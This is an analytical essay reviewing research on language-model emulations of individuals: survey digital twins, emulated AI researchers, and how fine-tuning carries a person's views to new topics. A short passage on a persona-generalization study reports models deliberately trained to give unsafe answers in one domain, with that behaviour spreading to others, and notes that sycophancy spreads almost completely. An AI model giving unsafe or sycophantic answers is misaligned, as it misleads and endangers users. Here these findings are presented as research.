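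The twins recovered a tenth of the person-by-item signal on average, but the share varied widely by topic. On ten questions about whether participants themselves supported particular policies, the twins recovered 13.4 of 55.7 points, or roughly a quarter. On 29 questions outside this policy task, they recovered 0.4 of 49.7 points, less than 1%. This is probably because every record included the participant's party and political ideology, which are informative about policy support, while nothing in the records was as informative about most of the other questions. Ahn and colleagues consider their results consistent with this explanation, but note that the model may also have failed to use relevant information in the records.

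How closely a digital twin follows the individual seems to depend on how directly something in the person's record bears on the question. A political topic isn't enough by itself. In their new studies, Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political outcomes than on others. The studies included questions such as how people regard someone who donates to both parties, and it is less obvious what a participant's own party implies about that.

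This is discouraging for anyone hoping to infer a researcher's view on one topic from her views on many others. The earlier example, in which every pair of topics correlated equally, assumed that the person signal made up 30% of the variance in real views. In Twin-2K-500 it makes up about 10% of the stable variance (6.4 of 61.2 points). With that figure in the example, knowing her views on every other topic would reduce the standard deviation on licensing from 20 points to only 18.9, rather than 16.7. Researchers could be easier to predict than this, because topics within one research field are probably more closely related than a survey's mixture of personality items, policies and judgement tasks.

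Answers to particular questions predict each other to some extent. For comparison, Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression (a standard method for making predictions from many variables) to the records used to build the twins. Unlike the twins, it could learn from other participants' answers to the target question. It accounted for 15.4% of the variance, more than the entire person signal, so part of that must have come from links between specific questions. Still, this is only a quarter of the stable signal. A better method might extract more, but most of what distinguishes people on a given question seems to be absent from their answers to the others, or at least hard to find there.

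The twins' 5.3% is about a third of what the regression achieved, so they also failed to use some of the useful information in the records. Peng and colleagues made a similar comparison using XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Even after XGBoost was trained on 650 participants' answers to the target question, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins did as well as a version trained on about 180 participants, a respectable result for a model that had seen no answers to the question. These results suggest that no method could predict the answers very accurately from these records.

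Richer records helped less and less. Ahn and colleagues found that the twins accounted for 0.1% of the variance in Peng and colleagues' studies with no personal information, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full record. Most of the improvement from the full record came from the person signal, which the demographic version had not recovered at all. The person-by-item signal rose only from 3.1 to 4.3 points, so fourteen demographic facts had already supplied nearly three quarters of what the twins captured about people's particular opinions. Other models and instructions to reason step by step did no better, and two fine-tuned versions did worse.

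### Too little variety, or too much?

Digital twins' answers varied less than people's, with a smaller standard deviation on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues took this to mean that the twins' answers are overly "shrunk" toward the underlying model's own answers, which still have too much influence after the model is given the person's record.

But by the spread rule derived earlier, a correlation of about 0.2 would justify only about a fifth of the human spread. At temperature 0, the correlation is 0.23, so the justified share is 23%. Ahn and colleagues put the twins' actual spread at 63% of the human spread for the median question. The twins therefore vary less than people, but nearly three times as much as the correlation justifies. This comparison combines figures from Peng and colleagues with figures from Ahn and colleagues, and isn't taken from either paper.

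Dividing 0.23 by 0.63 gives 0.37, the slope of the line that predicts people's deviations from the mean from their twins' deviations. If a twin's answer is 20 points above the mean on a 100-point scale, its human's answer will, on average, be only about 7 points above it. Much of the twin's deviation therefore reflects how the model reads the person's record rather than how the person answers.

The same numbers look like shrinkage when we start from how far a person is from average. When a person is 20 points above average, the twin moves only about 3 points in that direction, which is presumably the pattern Peng and colleagues had in mind. Yet a twin that made the best use of equally weak information would move only about 1 point. The ridge regression shows that the records justify somewhat more movement in the right directions. So the twins seem to respond too little to the informative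 parts of a record and too much to other parts, which can't be seen from their overall spread.

It also helps explain why the item mean predicts answers better than the twins do. A twin whose answers are right on average for every question, with a correlation of 0.23 and a spread of 0.63, would have an expected squared error about 10% higher than a model that gives everyone the item mean. Multiplying each of the twin's deviations from the item mean by 0.37 would reduce its squared error to about 5% below that model's. The actual twins' averages are also often wrong, which adds to their error. Making the twins more varied in the hope of making them more individual would increase the error further.

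The calculation is rough because it pairs an average correlation with a median spread, and the two papers use slightly different sets of outcomes. But the pattern recurs in the other datasets that Ahn and colleagues studied. Twins on the original Twin-2K-500 questions have a correlation of about 0.23 and a spread of 0.58. The figures are about 0.14 and 0.49 for a fine-tuned model tested on new social science experiments, and about 0.33 and 0.99 for GPT-3 on a survey from the 2016 US election. GPT-3's answers varied almost exactly as much as the voters' answers did, but they often didn't match those of the individual voters.

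Twins can be far more uniform in other settings. *The Persona Fidelity Gap* (2026) compares the preferences of real Amazon customers with those of personas that two language models built from customers' review histories. On a similarity measure where 1 means pointing in the same direction, personas within a group scored 0.94 to 0.99 with each other, while matched real customers scored 0.56 to 0.68. The personas still did well when scored one item at a time. They look "shrunk", but judging whether they are too uniform for what their histories reveal would require knowing how well each one tracks its own customer.

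### People with unusual traits

When a model emulates researchers with heterodox views, its performance on unusual people matters more than its performance on average ones. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) examined this directly in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*. They gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 users and asked each model to answer a 60-item personality questionnaire as each user would. The questionnaire measures the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) on scales from 1 to 5, and the users' real scores were known.

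GPT-4's scores for openness were off by 0.50 points on average, compared with 0.68 for a baseline that drew scores at random from the general population. But its error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and 1.1 for the least open quarter. Since half of the users scored 4.25 or more, a model that rated nearly everyone as open-minded would produce the same pattern. Two smaller models, Gemma and Llama, had an average error of 0.47 on this trait without being given any posts. In general, the models were most accurate for users near the middle of each scale, and often gave users at the extremes answers closer to the average.

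That pattern alone isn't a fault, since even justified shrinkage produces the largest errors for people with extreme traits. Stronger evidence of a fault is that the posts improved predictions over those of models that had read nothing only for some traits and some models. Di Cursi and colleagues also gave the models each user's true trait scores, so they didn't have to infer them. With evidence that strong, a model should hardly shrink at all. Only GPT-4 reliably produced matching answers for both high and low scorers, most clearly for extraversion and neuroticism. The other models still often fell back toward typical answers at one or both ends of the scale. So at least in weaker models, some of the fallback happens even when the evidence is stated explicitly.

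Longer texts didn't reliably help either. As Di Cursi and colleagues gave GPT-4 more of the six longest texts, its error fell for some traits and users, stayed flat for others and sometimes rose. This is limited evidence, because the average user had written 867 words of short posts, GPT-4 is several generations old, and the other models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. A researcher's collected papers contain far more evidence about what the author thinks, and that evidence is far more deliberate. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that each additional page makes an emulation more faithful.

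In their larger sample, Peng and colleagues found that twins tended to be more accurate for people with moderate political views than for those with strong ones, and for people with more education and higher incomes. The average researcher may therefore be easier to emulate than the average survey participant, but this advantage may not extend to opinions that few other educated people share.

### Where twins do much better

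The most favourable individual-level results come from Germany. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 participants in the Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed German households since 1984. Each full record contained answers to 38 demographic questions and 728 others, and the twins predicted answers to 183 more. The models were open-weight and small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Even so, the best correlation was 0.590, three times the figure Peng and colleagues reported, and the best accuracy was 0.788.

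Personal information also mattered far more. In one configuration, accuracy rose from about 0.65 with no personal data to 0.762 with the full record, compared with a gain of 0.014 in Peng and colleagues' studies. These twins also moved away from the default answer when the person differed from it. Kinzinger and Hartmann sorted the questions by how well the model did with no personal data, and found that going from demographics to the full record added 8.6 percentage points on the hardest third and 2.2 on the easiest.

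The main reason is probably that the test questions were similar to those in the record. Kinzinger and Hartmann set aside a random fifth of the panel's questions, excluding the core demographic ones, as the test. The twins therefore had to predict answers about people's work, housing, income and families from other answers about the same subjects. Kinzinger and Hartmann had removed near-duplicates, but much about a person's working life and housing can still be inferred from their job and rent. Peng and colleagues instead asked new questions from new studies, which is closer to asking about a topic the record doesn't cover.

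The people in the German sample were also easier to tell apart. The panel includes many migrants and refugees, and 22% of the test questions concerned migration and integration. Demographic facts alone gave correlations between 0.25 and 0.36, compared with 0.145 in the American studies. Kinzinger and Hartmann offer the compatible explanation that each added answer in their panel reveals more about the person than an answer in Twin-2K-500 does.

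Their twins varied about as much as people, which they count as a success, but by the spread rule this is too much variation for prediction. Their best model overall, Qwen 3, had an average correlation of 0.43 and a spread of 0.99, so its deviations were more than twice as large as they should have been. Part of this variation probably came from sampling, because the model ran at a temperature above 0. Twins need such variation to reproduce the diversity of a population, but it only adds error to an emulation of one particular person.

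The format of the record also affected accuracy, which was higher with raw questions and answers than with a written summary, by 7 percentage points on average for one model, though correlations hardly changed. One participant had chosen the lowest of six options for whether she gets annoyed when others take her attention away. The summary recorded only that she does not react with annoyance, not how strongly she had answered. Summaries of a researcher's positions could easily lose degrees of confidence in the same way.

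A second favourable result appears to contradict the American findings outright. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, accepted at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) conclude that language models can "precisely predict individual participants' psychological traits from minimal data". They gave models the answers of 816 Chinese participants to 20 personality items. The models then had to predict each participant's answers to nine other questionnaires on topics such as stress, anxiety, resilience and attitudes to risk.

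The main measure of success was whether the predictions reproduced the correlations between scales. If people with more mood swings also report more stress, the predicted answers should show the same link. Across all pairs of scales, the correlations in the models' answers closely matched the human ones, with an R² above 0.88. But a model can reproduce that pattern using only general associations between traits. It would predict high stress for everyone with frequent mood swings, including the many who are fairly calm, and the correlation would still have the right sign and roughly the right relative size. The R² reflects how well the models capture these general associations, so it can't be compared with a correlation of 0.2 between individuals and their twins.

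The models also exaggerated the correlations between scales, which were about 1.4 times as strong in predictions from Google's Gemini 2.5 as in the human data. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the models filtering out the noise in human answers, and show that adding random noise to the predictions weakens the effect. Some exaggeration would be expected anyway, because when a model predicts nine questionnaires from the same 20 answers, its predictions contain little except what those answers imply. They therefore fit together more neatly than real people's answers do. An emulated researcher could become too coherent in the same way, with every opinion following from a few known commitments.

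Even with these qualifications, the study is good evidence about one step of the process. The models approached the accuracy of algorithms trained directly on the participants' data, although they had seen none of it. So for well-studied personality traits, they seem able to estimate quite accurately how much one answer should change the prediction of another (ρ in the terms used earlier). Psychologists have written about these traits for decades, and a model can learn the relationships from that literature. No comparable literature covers how an alignment researcher's views on inspecting networks relate to her views on licensing, so a model would have to work that out from a few hundred people's writings or from the arguments themselves.

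We can learn little about that last possibility from survey twins. A questionnaire records that someone opposes a policy but not why, so the twins had almost no stated reasons to derive a new answer from. A researcher's corpus consists mostly of reasons, which is the best argument for expecting an emulated researcher to do better than these twins on topics the personal data doesn't cover.

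## What happens when real researchers are emulated on unfamiliar topics

A benchmark by Gu and colleagues tests fairly directly whether a researcher's reasons carry over to new subjects. It covers 217 AI researchers and holds back each one's most recent research topic. A model reads some of the researcher's papers on earlier topics, then proposes a solution to a problem from the held-back topic. The earlier papers often visibly influenced the proposals, but brought them little or no closer to what the researcher had done.

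### From one research topic to the next

Gu and colleagues ran their main experiments on 100 of the researchers, all prominent, who averaged about 19 first-author papers each. Ten senior PhD students sorted each researcher's papers by topic and copied out the parts of every introduction that gave the background, motivation, approach and solution. The test topic for each researcher was the one with the latest average publication date, typically about two years after that of the earlier topics.

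For each test paper, the model received the background section, which describes the problem, and had to write the approach and solution. Gu and colleagues varied what else it could read across five conditions. The first gave it nothing more, to show what the model writes by default. The second gave it extracts from two papers by another researcher chosen at random. The third, which was the main condition, gave it two papers by the test paper's author on earlier topics. The fourth gave it two of the author's other papers on the test topic, and the fifth gave it the real motivation and core idea of the test paper.

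GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, graded each proposal from 1 to 5 on its similarity to the real paper and on its consistency with five parts of a profile of the author's thinking. These were the author's basic premises, strategic preferences, patterns of argument, vocabulary and "taboos", meaning approaches the author avoids or criticizes. The table shows the premise grades for three models' proposals and the similarity grades for GPT-5.1's proposals.

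| What the model could read besides the problem | Premises, GPT-5.1 | Premises, Gemini 2.5 | Premises, Qwen 3 (8B) | Similarity to the real paper, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.16 | 3.81 | 3.51 | 3.64 |
| Another researcher's papers | 4.08 | 3.54 | 3.28 | 3.49 |
| The author's papers on earlier topics | 4.26 | 3.78 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| The author's papers on the test topic | 4.51 | 4.10 | 4.07 | 3.72 |
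| The real motivation and core idea | 4.64 | 4.27 | 4.29 | 3.99 |

GPT-5.1 scored 0.48 points higher when given the core idea than when given nothing about the author's thinking. The earlier papers accounted for 0.10 points of that gain, and papers on the test topic accounted for 0.35. For the other two models in the table, and for Llama 3.1, the earlier papers did not raise the grade for premises.

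The similarity grades are more discouraging. Of the 19 models Gu and colleagues tested, 18 wrote proposals that were slightly less similar to the real paper after reading the author's earlier work than after reading nothing. The other model's grade was unchanged. On this scale, a 3 means the right problem with a very different method, and a 4 means the same core idea. A 3 is not much of an achievement, since the prompt already states the problem.

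Gu and colleagues draw a more positive conclusion about the first step, which they call behavioural simulation. Because an author's own papers gave better results than a stranger's, they infer that the models respond to who the author is. This is probably true to some extent, but the comparison can't establish it. A randomly chosen stranger may work in a different part of AI, so a model working on a translation problem may be given papers on image recognition. The author's earlier papers are likely to come from a neighbouring field. A better control would be papers by someone else who had worked on the same earlier topics.

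The same doubt applies to the large gain from papers on the test topic. Those papers show how the author approaches the subject, but they also contain a lot of information about it, so a close colleague's papers might have helped nearly as much. Either way, once the model has two of the author's papers on a topic, that topic is no longer a good example of a silent topic.

### A high grade for knowing nothing

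A model given no history of the author shouldn't average more than 4, but GPT-5.1 averaged 4.16. Under the grading instructions, a 3 is for work that "could have been written by any researcher in the field", and a 4 is for work that captures the core of the author's thinking.

The model may have had help from the background section, which comes from the author's own introduction and so already frames the problem in the author's way. It could also have read the test papers in pre-training, since all of them were public, and the judge may have been generous. But the result is also what one would expect if the generic answer is usually good, as it was for survey questions, where the item mean beat the digital twins. With no personal information, going from Llama 3.1 to GPT-5.1 raised the grade for premises by 1.13 points, over ten times what GPT-5.1 gained from the author's earlier papers. A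 model can therefore seem to emulate an author more closely just because it is better at research.

The author's taboos carried over more consistently than the rest of the profile. Adding the author's earlier papers raised the grade for avoiding those taboos in all 19 models, though for GPT-5.1 only from 4.40 to 4.42. Every model also scored higher with the author's papers than with a stranger's. This is weak evidence, because a proposal can avoid a method by accident, but rejections plausibly transfer more easily than positive ideas. Someone who has repeatedly attacked a method for ignoring theory will probably dislike it on the next problem too, while what they would do instead depends much more on the problem.

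### Copying the method and missing the aim

Three PhD students also rated proposals by GPT-5.1 and by a much larger version of Qwen 3, using one test paper from each of the 100 researchers.

| Human rating | GPT-5.1, earlier topics | GPT-5.1, test topic | Qwen 3 (235B), earlier topics | Qwen 3 (235B), test topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relation to the author's thinking | 9% | 3% | 11% | 3% |
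| Simple imitation of past research | 51% | 26% | 58% | 35% |
| Failed attempt to transfer the thinking | 38% | 67% | 31% | 60% |
| Successful transfer | 2% | 4% | 0% | 1% |

Given only the author's earlier papers, the models succeeded in 0 to 2% of cases and imitated old research more than half of the time. Gu and colleagues describe this as a lazy tendency to borrow techniques from those papers, or to disregard them, instead of working out how the author thinks.

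In one example, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 emulated a researcher who had built a dataset of sentences containing words such as "and" and "or", and had worked on grading students' short answers. The new problem was whether language models can teach weaker models. Qwen 3 proposed to build on the old dataset and reuse its training method and its special representations of sentences, none of which has much to do with teaching. In the real paper, the stronger model can give only a limited number of explanations, so it gives them where it predicts they will help the weaker model most.

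GPT-5.1 made a more sensible proposal when emulating another researcher, whose two earlier papers had used the web as a free source of training examples for problems of grammar and word meaning. Asked about opinions on Twitter, it suggested treating "the Web and social platforms themselves as an implicit training set", with hashtags as free labels. This extends the earlier work naturally, but the real paper describes a public competition in which 46 teams tested their systems on the same annotated messages. Nothing in the two earlier papers pointed to a competition, so even an ideal emulation would probably have missed it.

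In these failures, the models responded to the corpus, but often to its least transferable parts. This differs from a retreat to the field's consensus. Similarly, the survey twins varied more than their accuracy justified. An emulation that relies on those parts of the corpus is harder to catch than one that gives generic answers, because the familiar methods make it look personal.

### How much weight the benchmark can bear

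Several features of the design probably make emulation look worse than it is. In their standard prompt, Gu and colleagues don't name the researcher or ask the model to imitate that person. They tell the model that it is a brilliant researcher facing a new challenge, and offer the earlier papers as possible inspiration. They also give it very little to read. Extracts from two papers average fewer than 1,000 tokens in total, whereas a researcher's collected papers could run to hundreds of thousands. They tested GPT-5.1, which several generations of models have since overtaken.

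The task is easier than real use in other ways too. The prompt supplies the problem, although choosing problems is a large part of a researcher's judgement. The models may also have seen the answers.

The grades may be too high or too low. An AI judge assigned them using a profile that describes how the test paper continues the author's earlier work. If the author had changed direction, the profile would largely leave out the change, and a model that predicted it would get little credit. Agreement among the three human raters was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They rated only the models' proposals, without the authors' real introductions mixed in unlabelled, so we can't tell how hard it is to earn the top rating. The models rarely earned it even with papers on the test topic, so the standard may have been very strict.

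All of this rests on introductions, which authors write after the work is done. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that peer discussion, revision and the conventions of the field shape the reasoning in an introduction. Authors may present a lucky discovery as the planned result of a principle. Introductions are therefore a poor record of how authors chose what to try, and they make different authors look more alike.

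The similarity results seem the most reliable because they compare proposals with real papers and repeat across 19 models. They support the limited conclusion that giving a model two of someone's old papers does not lead it to reproduce that person's thinking about a new topic.

Gu and colleagues got better results with a more elaborate prompt, which had Qwen 3's 8-billion-parameter version draft a proposal, search the author's earlier work for relevant details, and rewrite the draft to fit a written profile of the author. The grade for premises rose from 3.51 to 4.01, though part of that gain may be artificial because the profile used the same five headings as the grading. Similarity to the real paper also rose, from 3.41 with no history to 3.64, and the shared headings are less likely to explain that gain. The same method barely helped Llama 3.1 (3.22 to 3.24), and training models on the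 papers mostly improved the match in wording. A description of how someone thinks may transfer better than examples of their work, if the model is good enough to use it.

### Easier questions, inside the record

Other emulations of researchers have had better results, but on questions much closer to what the person had already written. An early example is a model of Daniel Dennett, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness and free will. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles. They asked Dennett ten questions on themes he had written about, and collected four answers to each from the model without discarding any. Participants were then asked to pick out Dennett's answer from the five.

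The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked out his answers 51% of the time. Schwitzgebel and colleagues had expected 80%, and guessing would have given 20%. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's own. This was impressive for a model that is now very old, but the test measured whether an answer could pass for Dennett's, which is easier than saying what he would say. On free will, the most popular answer was a standard talking point of compatibilism, the view that free will can exist in a world governed by cause and effect. Dennett held that view, but so do many other philosophers. Schwitzgebel and colleagues warned that the model did not reliably represent his opinions.

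*MirrorMind* tests its system on 200 scientists from many fields, each with 30 to 60 publications. Half of the questions ask whether the scientist has worked on a particular concept, which is a matter of record. The others list ten candidate papers and ask which one the scientist wrote next. Using GPT-4o-mini, the full system picked the right paper 52.4% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the same model without the memory system and 10% for random guessing.

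Most of the success therefore came without the memory system, presumably because the question includes the scientist's recent papers. A scientist's next paper usually continues the last few, so a model can do well by choosing the most similar subject. The questions are also within or close to the recorded topics, and the correct answer is one of the listed options. Publication records are an imperfect guide to a scientist's taste, since they also depend on collaborators, funding and what journals accept. These results show that a good memory system helps a model predict which subject a scientist will work on next. They leave open whether the model could predict the scientist's views on a subject far from their earlier work.

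### What researchers say about their own profiles

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) asked researchers whether they accepted a model's description of them, which can't be determined from publication records. Their system, MyScholarQA, infers statements about a user's knowledge, positions, audience and ways of working and writing from a handful of papers, then uses this profile to suggest how to tailor a literature report. Twenty-one computer scientists each supplied five papers and spent up to 90 minutes judging the results.

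The researchers were satisfied with 73% of the output, which included profile statements, suggestions and parts of reports. Some were surprised by how much the system had noticed. In an earlier pilot with five users, one said the profile captured what they had in mind but had never expressed. If so, the system inferred something that wasn't in the record, although people also tend to recognize themselves in fairly general descriptions.

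Of the complaints about profiles, 12.8% were about statements that only described a convention of the field, such as that a researcher lists their contributions. This is a small, harmless case of presenting a consensus as somebody's own view. Another 17.9% were about generalizations that held for only some of the papers, and 12.2% were about contrasts that misrepresented the user, sometimes by reversing their position.

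All of these statements concerned topics covered in the supplied papers, where a model should perform best. But the papers were not always the participants' own. Participants could also bring work that inspired them or that they wished they had written, so some of the mistakes may have arisen because the papers were an ambiguous record of their views.

Balepur and colleagues then tested whether AI judges could have found the problems. They gave four models the same material the users had seen, with definitions and examples of each type of error, and asked which outputs the users had disliked. No model significantly beat always giving the more common answer. This is a reason for caution about every grade GPT-5-nano assigned in Gu and colleagues' benchmark. Satisfaction isn't the same as accuracy, but a model that can't predict when people would find a description of themselves wrong may also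 be poor at judging whose thinking a proposal resembles.

Gwern, judging less formally, finds chatbots surprisingly bad at imitating him. He should be an easy case, since he has published an enormous amount of writing online and much of it is in models' pre-training data. He considers the chatbots' ideas shallow and complains that they don't draw on his relevant essays or notes. To him, GPT-3 seemed to understand "Gwern" better in 2020 than GPT-5.5 Pro did in 2026, even though the newer model is far more intelligent and has access to millions more tokens of his writing.

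This is one informed observer's account, and he was also arguing for a different kind of personalized model. He reports no blind comparison, and a writer may judge imitations of himself more harshly than other readers would. He notes that OpenAI deliberately limits imitation of authors' styles, so some of what he saw may reflect that restriction rather than a lack of ability. But if he is roughly right, a large corpus and a capable model aren't enough by themselves.

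### From survey participants to researchers

As with survey twins, generic answers seem to score well for emulated researchers, and personal information seems to help most when it bears directly on the question. Papers on the test topic, for example, helped GPT-5.1 most.

The effect sizes measured for the twins can't be applied to emulated researchers. Gu and colleagues gave each researcher a different problem, so there is no item mean to measure deviations from, and a consistency grade can't be converted into a correlation. There is therefore no figure for researchers comparable to the tenth of the person-by-item signal that the twins recovered. Getting one would require asking many researchers the same questions on subjects they had never written about, then comparing their answers with those of their emulations.

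None of the studies above combined a full record with questions far outside it. The Dennett model had the full record but answered familiar questions, while Gu and colleagues chose less familiar questions but supplied only two short extracts. A test with a full record and unfamiliar questions might well turn out better than the survey results, because researchers' papers give reasons as well as positions, and nineteen full papers contain several times as much text as the record behind a twin.

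Gu and colleagues selected highly influential researchers, whose approaches many others have adopted. A model's generic proposal is likely to resemble their work because the field has learned from them. For a researcher whom most of the field ignores, the generic proposal would be further from what that researcher would actually propose, so the corpus would have to change it more. An average grade over prominent researchers gives little idea of how often the corpus would change it enough.

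The results for taboos suggest that an emulation of such a researcher might get her objections right more often than the alternatives she would propose. Our sceptic's emulation could correctly refuse to base a licensing scheme on inspecting networks, because she has often criticized inspection. It would still need another basis for granting licences, and if her papers don't suggest one, it could take the rest of the scheme from the field's usual proposals.

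## What fine-tuning on one person carries over to new topics

Most of the emulations described so far get their information about the person they imitate from a prompt. Fine-tuning instead changes the model's weights, which affect every answer, so it could in principle carry a researcher's way of thinking to subjects she never wrote about. This transfer has appeared in experiments with invented characters, sometimes dramatically, but mostly not in experiments with real people.

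### What the training rewards

During fine-tuning, a program takes a passage by the original and adjusts the weights so that each token she wrote becomes more probable, given the tokens before it. The quantity it reduces is the loss:

loss = − sum over tokens of log P(token | earlier tokens in the passage).

Every token counts equally in the training loss, whether it is a comma or the "not" in "inspection will not work", so features that recur throughout the text have the most influence. Suppose our sceptic's four hundred pages come to 250,000 tokens, and learning her vocabulary and sentence rhythm makes the average token 5% more probable. That lowers the total loss by about 12,200. If learning her scepticism about inspection doubles the probability of the correct next word in 300 places, the loss falls by only about 208. She never wrote about licensing, so training can't directly reward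 the model for getting her view on it right.

Papers also tend to state their positions early. If an abstract says that inspection will fail, for example, the model can predict much of the argument from the abstract, so training does little to store the view in its weights. Short answers to questions contain fewer such clues, so they may teach a view better than long papers.

The model learns a disposition that connects topics, such as distrust of any check that insiders carry out on themselves, only if it helps predict the text the researcher wrote. A shallower pattern often helps just as much. A model that predicts the word "brittle" soon after "interpretability" might do as well on her papers as one that has learned the distrust. The two models would differ only on new topics, such as licensing.

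Fine-tuning should therefore improve style first, and prompting alone imitates style poorly. In *PERSONALBENCH*, Sawant (2026) prompted a model to imitate 50 bloggers using samples or descriptions of their writing. On a measure of shared authorship, the imitations scored at most 0.51 when compared with their targets' real posts, lower than the average of 0.63 for posts by two different bloggers. Sawant suggests fine-tuning as a remedy but did not test it.

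### Small updates as a prior

Builders often fine-tune with low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights frozen and add a small correction. If W₀ is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted version is W₀ + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and an adapter of rank 16, the correction has about 131,000 adjustable numbers, under 1% of the original 16.8 million. The correction normally starts at zero, so the model begins training with its old behaviour, and a few passes over a small corpus may not change that behaviour much.

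A linear model shows what this does to silent topics. Let the features of a topic be a list of numbers x, and let the model's answer be w·x, the sum of those numbers multiplied by the weights w. Training on a single topic x₁ by gradient descent can change the weights only in the direction of x₁. If it moves the answer on x₁ by Δ, the answer on another topic x₂ moves by

Δ × (x₁·x₂) / (x₁·x₁).

If the two topics share no features, the second answer does not change. Otherwise it moves by a fraction of Δ that depends on the overlap. This has the same form as the earlier shrinkage estimate for licensing. The overlap corresponds to ρ, the correlation between views on the two topics, and the progress of training corresponds to w, the share of her apparent disagreement that the estimate keeps. The starting point μ is the model's answer before training. But the overlap inside a network need not equal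 the real correlation among researchers.

Pretraining also affects which features change. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) derives this effect exactly for diagonal linear networks, a very simple kind of network in which each feature has its own path from input to output. Among the solutions that fit the fine-tuning data, training selects the one with the lowest total penalty. For small changes, the penalty for giving a feature the weight z is about z²/(2s). In some of the regimes the paper describes, s is larger for features that pretraining used more, so giving those features the same weight adds a smaller penalty.

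Suppose two features would explain our sceptic's papers equally well, one for a familiar type of critic and the other for a combination of views peculiar to her. If s is nine times as large for the first feature, that feature accounts for 90% of the change. This is only a toy model, and for some initial settings the pretraining task makes no difference, but it suggests how fine-tuning could favour types of people that a model already represents.

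Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* that smaller updates mostly reduce what a model learns on every topic, rather than protecting topics missing from the training data. They trained five models to give unsafe answers on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe answers on others, such as do-it-yourself repairs. After they converted the percentages to a probit scale (the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve), the rates on the trained subject and on other subjects fell close to a straight line, which was roughly the same for different models. With a slope of 0.5, for example, training that raises the rate on medicine from 50% to 84% might raise the rate on repairs from 16% to 31%.

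Changing the adapter's rank, the length of training or the penalty on large weights mostly moved models along this line. In shrinkage terms, these choices change w but barely change ρ. Restricting training to certain layers did change the slope. For medicine and repairs, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. A builder who wants a researcher's outlook to spread might therefore try training the early layers, though nobody seems to have tested this on a real person's views. Sycophancy, the other trait Mukherjee and colleagues studied, spread almost completely whichever of these layers were trained.

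### Fine-tuning on real people

Ahn and colleagues examined two fine-tuned digital twins, and both did worse than the same models without fine-tuning. One was GPT-4.1, which Peng and colleagues had trained on participants' earlier survey answers. The other was the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, which Toubia and colleagues had lightly trained on 500 participants' records.

| | GPT-4.1, untuned | GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | GPT-4.1-mini, untuned | GPT-4.1-mini, fine-tuned |
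|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-by-item signal recovered, in points | 4.31 | 1.71 | 5.67 | 0.52 |
| Correlation between the twins' and people's average answers | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Typical error in the average answer, in points out of 100 | 8.6 | 20.3 | 11.5 | 11.8 |

Fine-tuning raised the spread of the GPT-4.1 twins' answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the added variety didn't match the differences between the actual participants, and the average answers got worse too. So the training changed answers to new questions a great deal, in directions that had little to do with the individual. Answers on topics the personal data doesn't cover stay near their starting point only while the update is small or those topics share few features with the ones it does cover.

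The developers of a third model fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 on 170 social science experiments from a collection called SocSci210 and held back another 40. According to Ahn and colleagues, its predictions explained 7.57% of the variance in people's deviations on the training studies and 0.73% on the held-out ones. A version trained to prefer better predictions over worse ones explained 3.65% and 1.83%. GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training, explained 1.77% on the held-out studies. Fine-tuning therefore helped the model a good deal on the questions it was trained on, but did little or nothing to help it tell people apart on new ones.

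These models all trained on pooled answers from many people and still needed information about each individual in the prompt. Pooled training rewards a model for patterns that hold across participants, so it is a poor test of whether weights can store a single person's outlook.

Gu and colleagues came closer to testing this by training a separate adapter for each AI researcher on that person's earlier topics. Compared with the untrained model, the adapters raised the five grades for consistency with the researcher's thinking by an average of about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The grade for basic premises went from 3.03 to 3.05 for Llama 3.1 and from 3.51 to 3.50 for Qwen 3. Similarity to the real paper hardly changed either.

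This result is weaker evidence against transfer than it looks, because the training was extremely light. Going by the benchmark's averages, each adapter had about ten papers to learn from, and the sections it learned to write totaled roughly 2,000 tokens. With batches of 16 papers, one pass over them would be a single update. Even the wording barely changed, as the share of the real paper's words that appeared in Qwen 3's proposals rose only from 23.1% to 23.4%. In Mukherjee and colleagues' terms, these models had hardly moved along the line, so there was little to transfer. However, Gu and colleagues did search for the best training settings, which is some reason to doubt that heavier training would have made the method work.

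Gu and colleagues also trained one model on all of the researchers together, placing a written profile of the author before each example. The match in wording clearly improved, but Qwen 3's grade for premises fell from 3.51 to 2.71. They think this kind of training averages away what is distinctive about each person. The model learned to write more like a typical introduction, as one would expect when the loss counts every word and most researchers use many of the same words.

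### Characters that spread

Training on an invented character can have far larger effects. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) started from the cognitive therapy idea that a core belief about oneself shapes what a person notices, how they explain events and whether they keep trying. They chose six such beliefs: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the three opposites. For each belief, GPT-4o wrote 343 immediate reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. The training examples for the six beliefs differed only in these reactions, which almost never named the belief.

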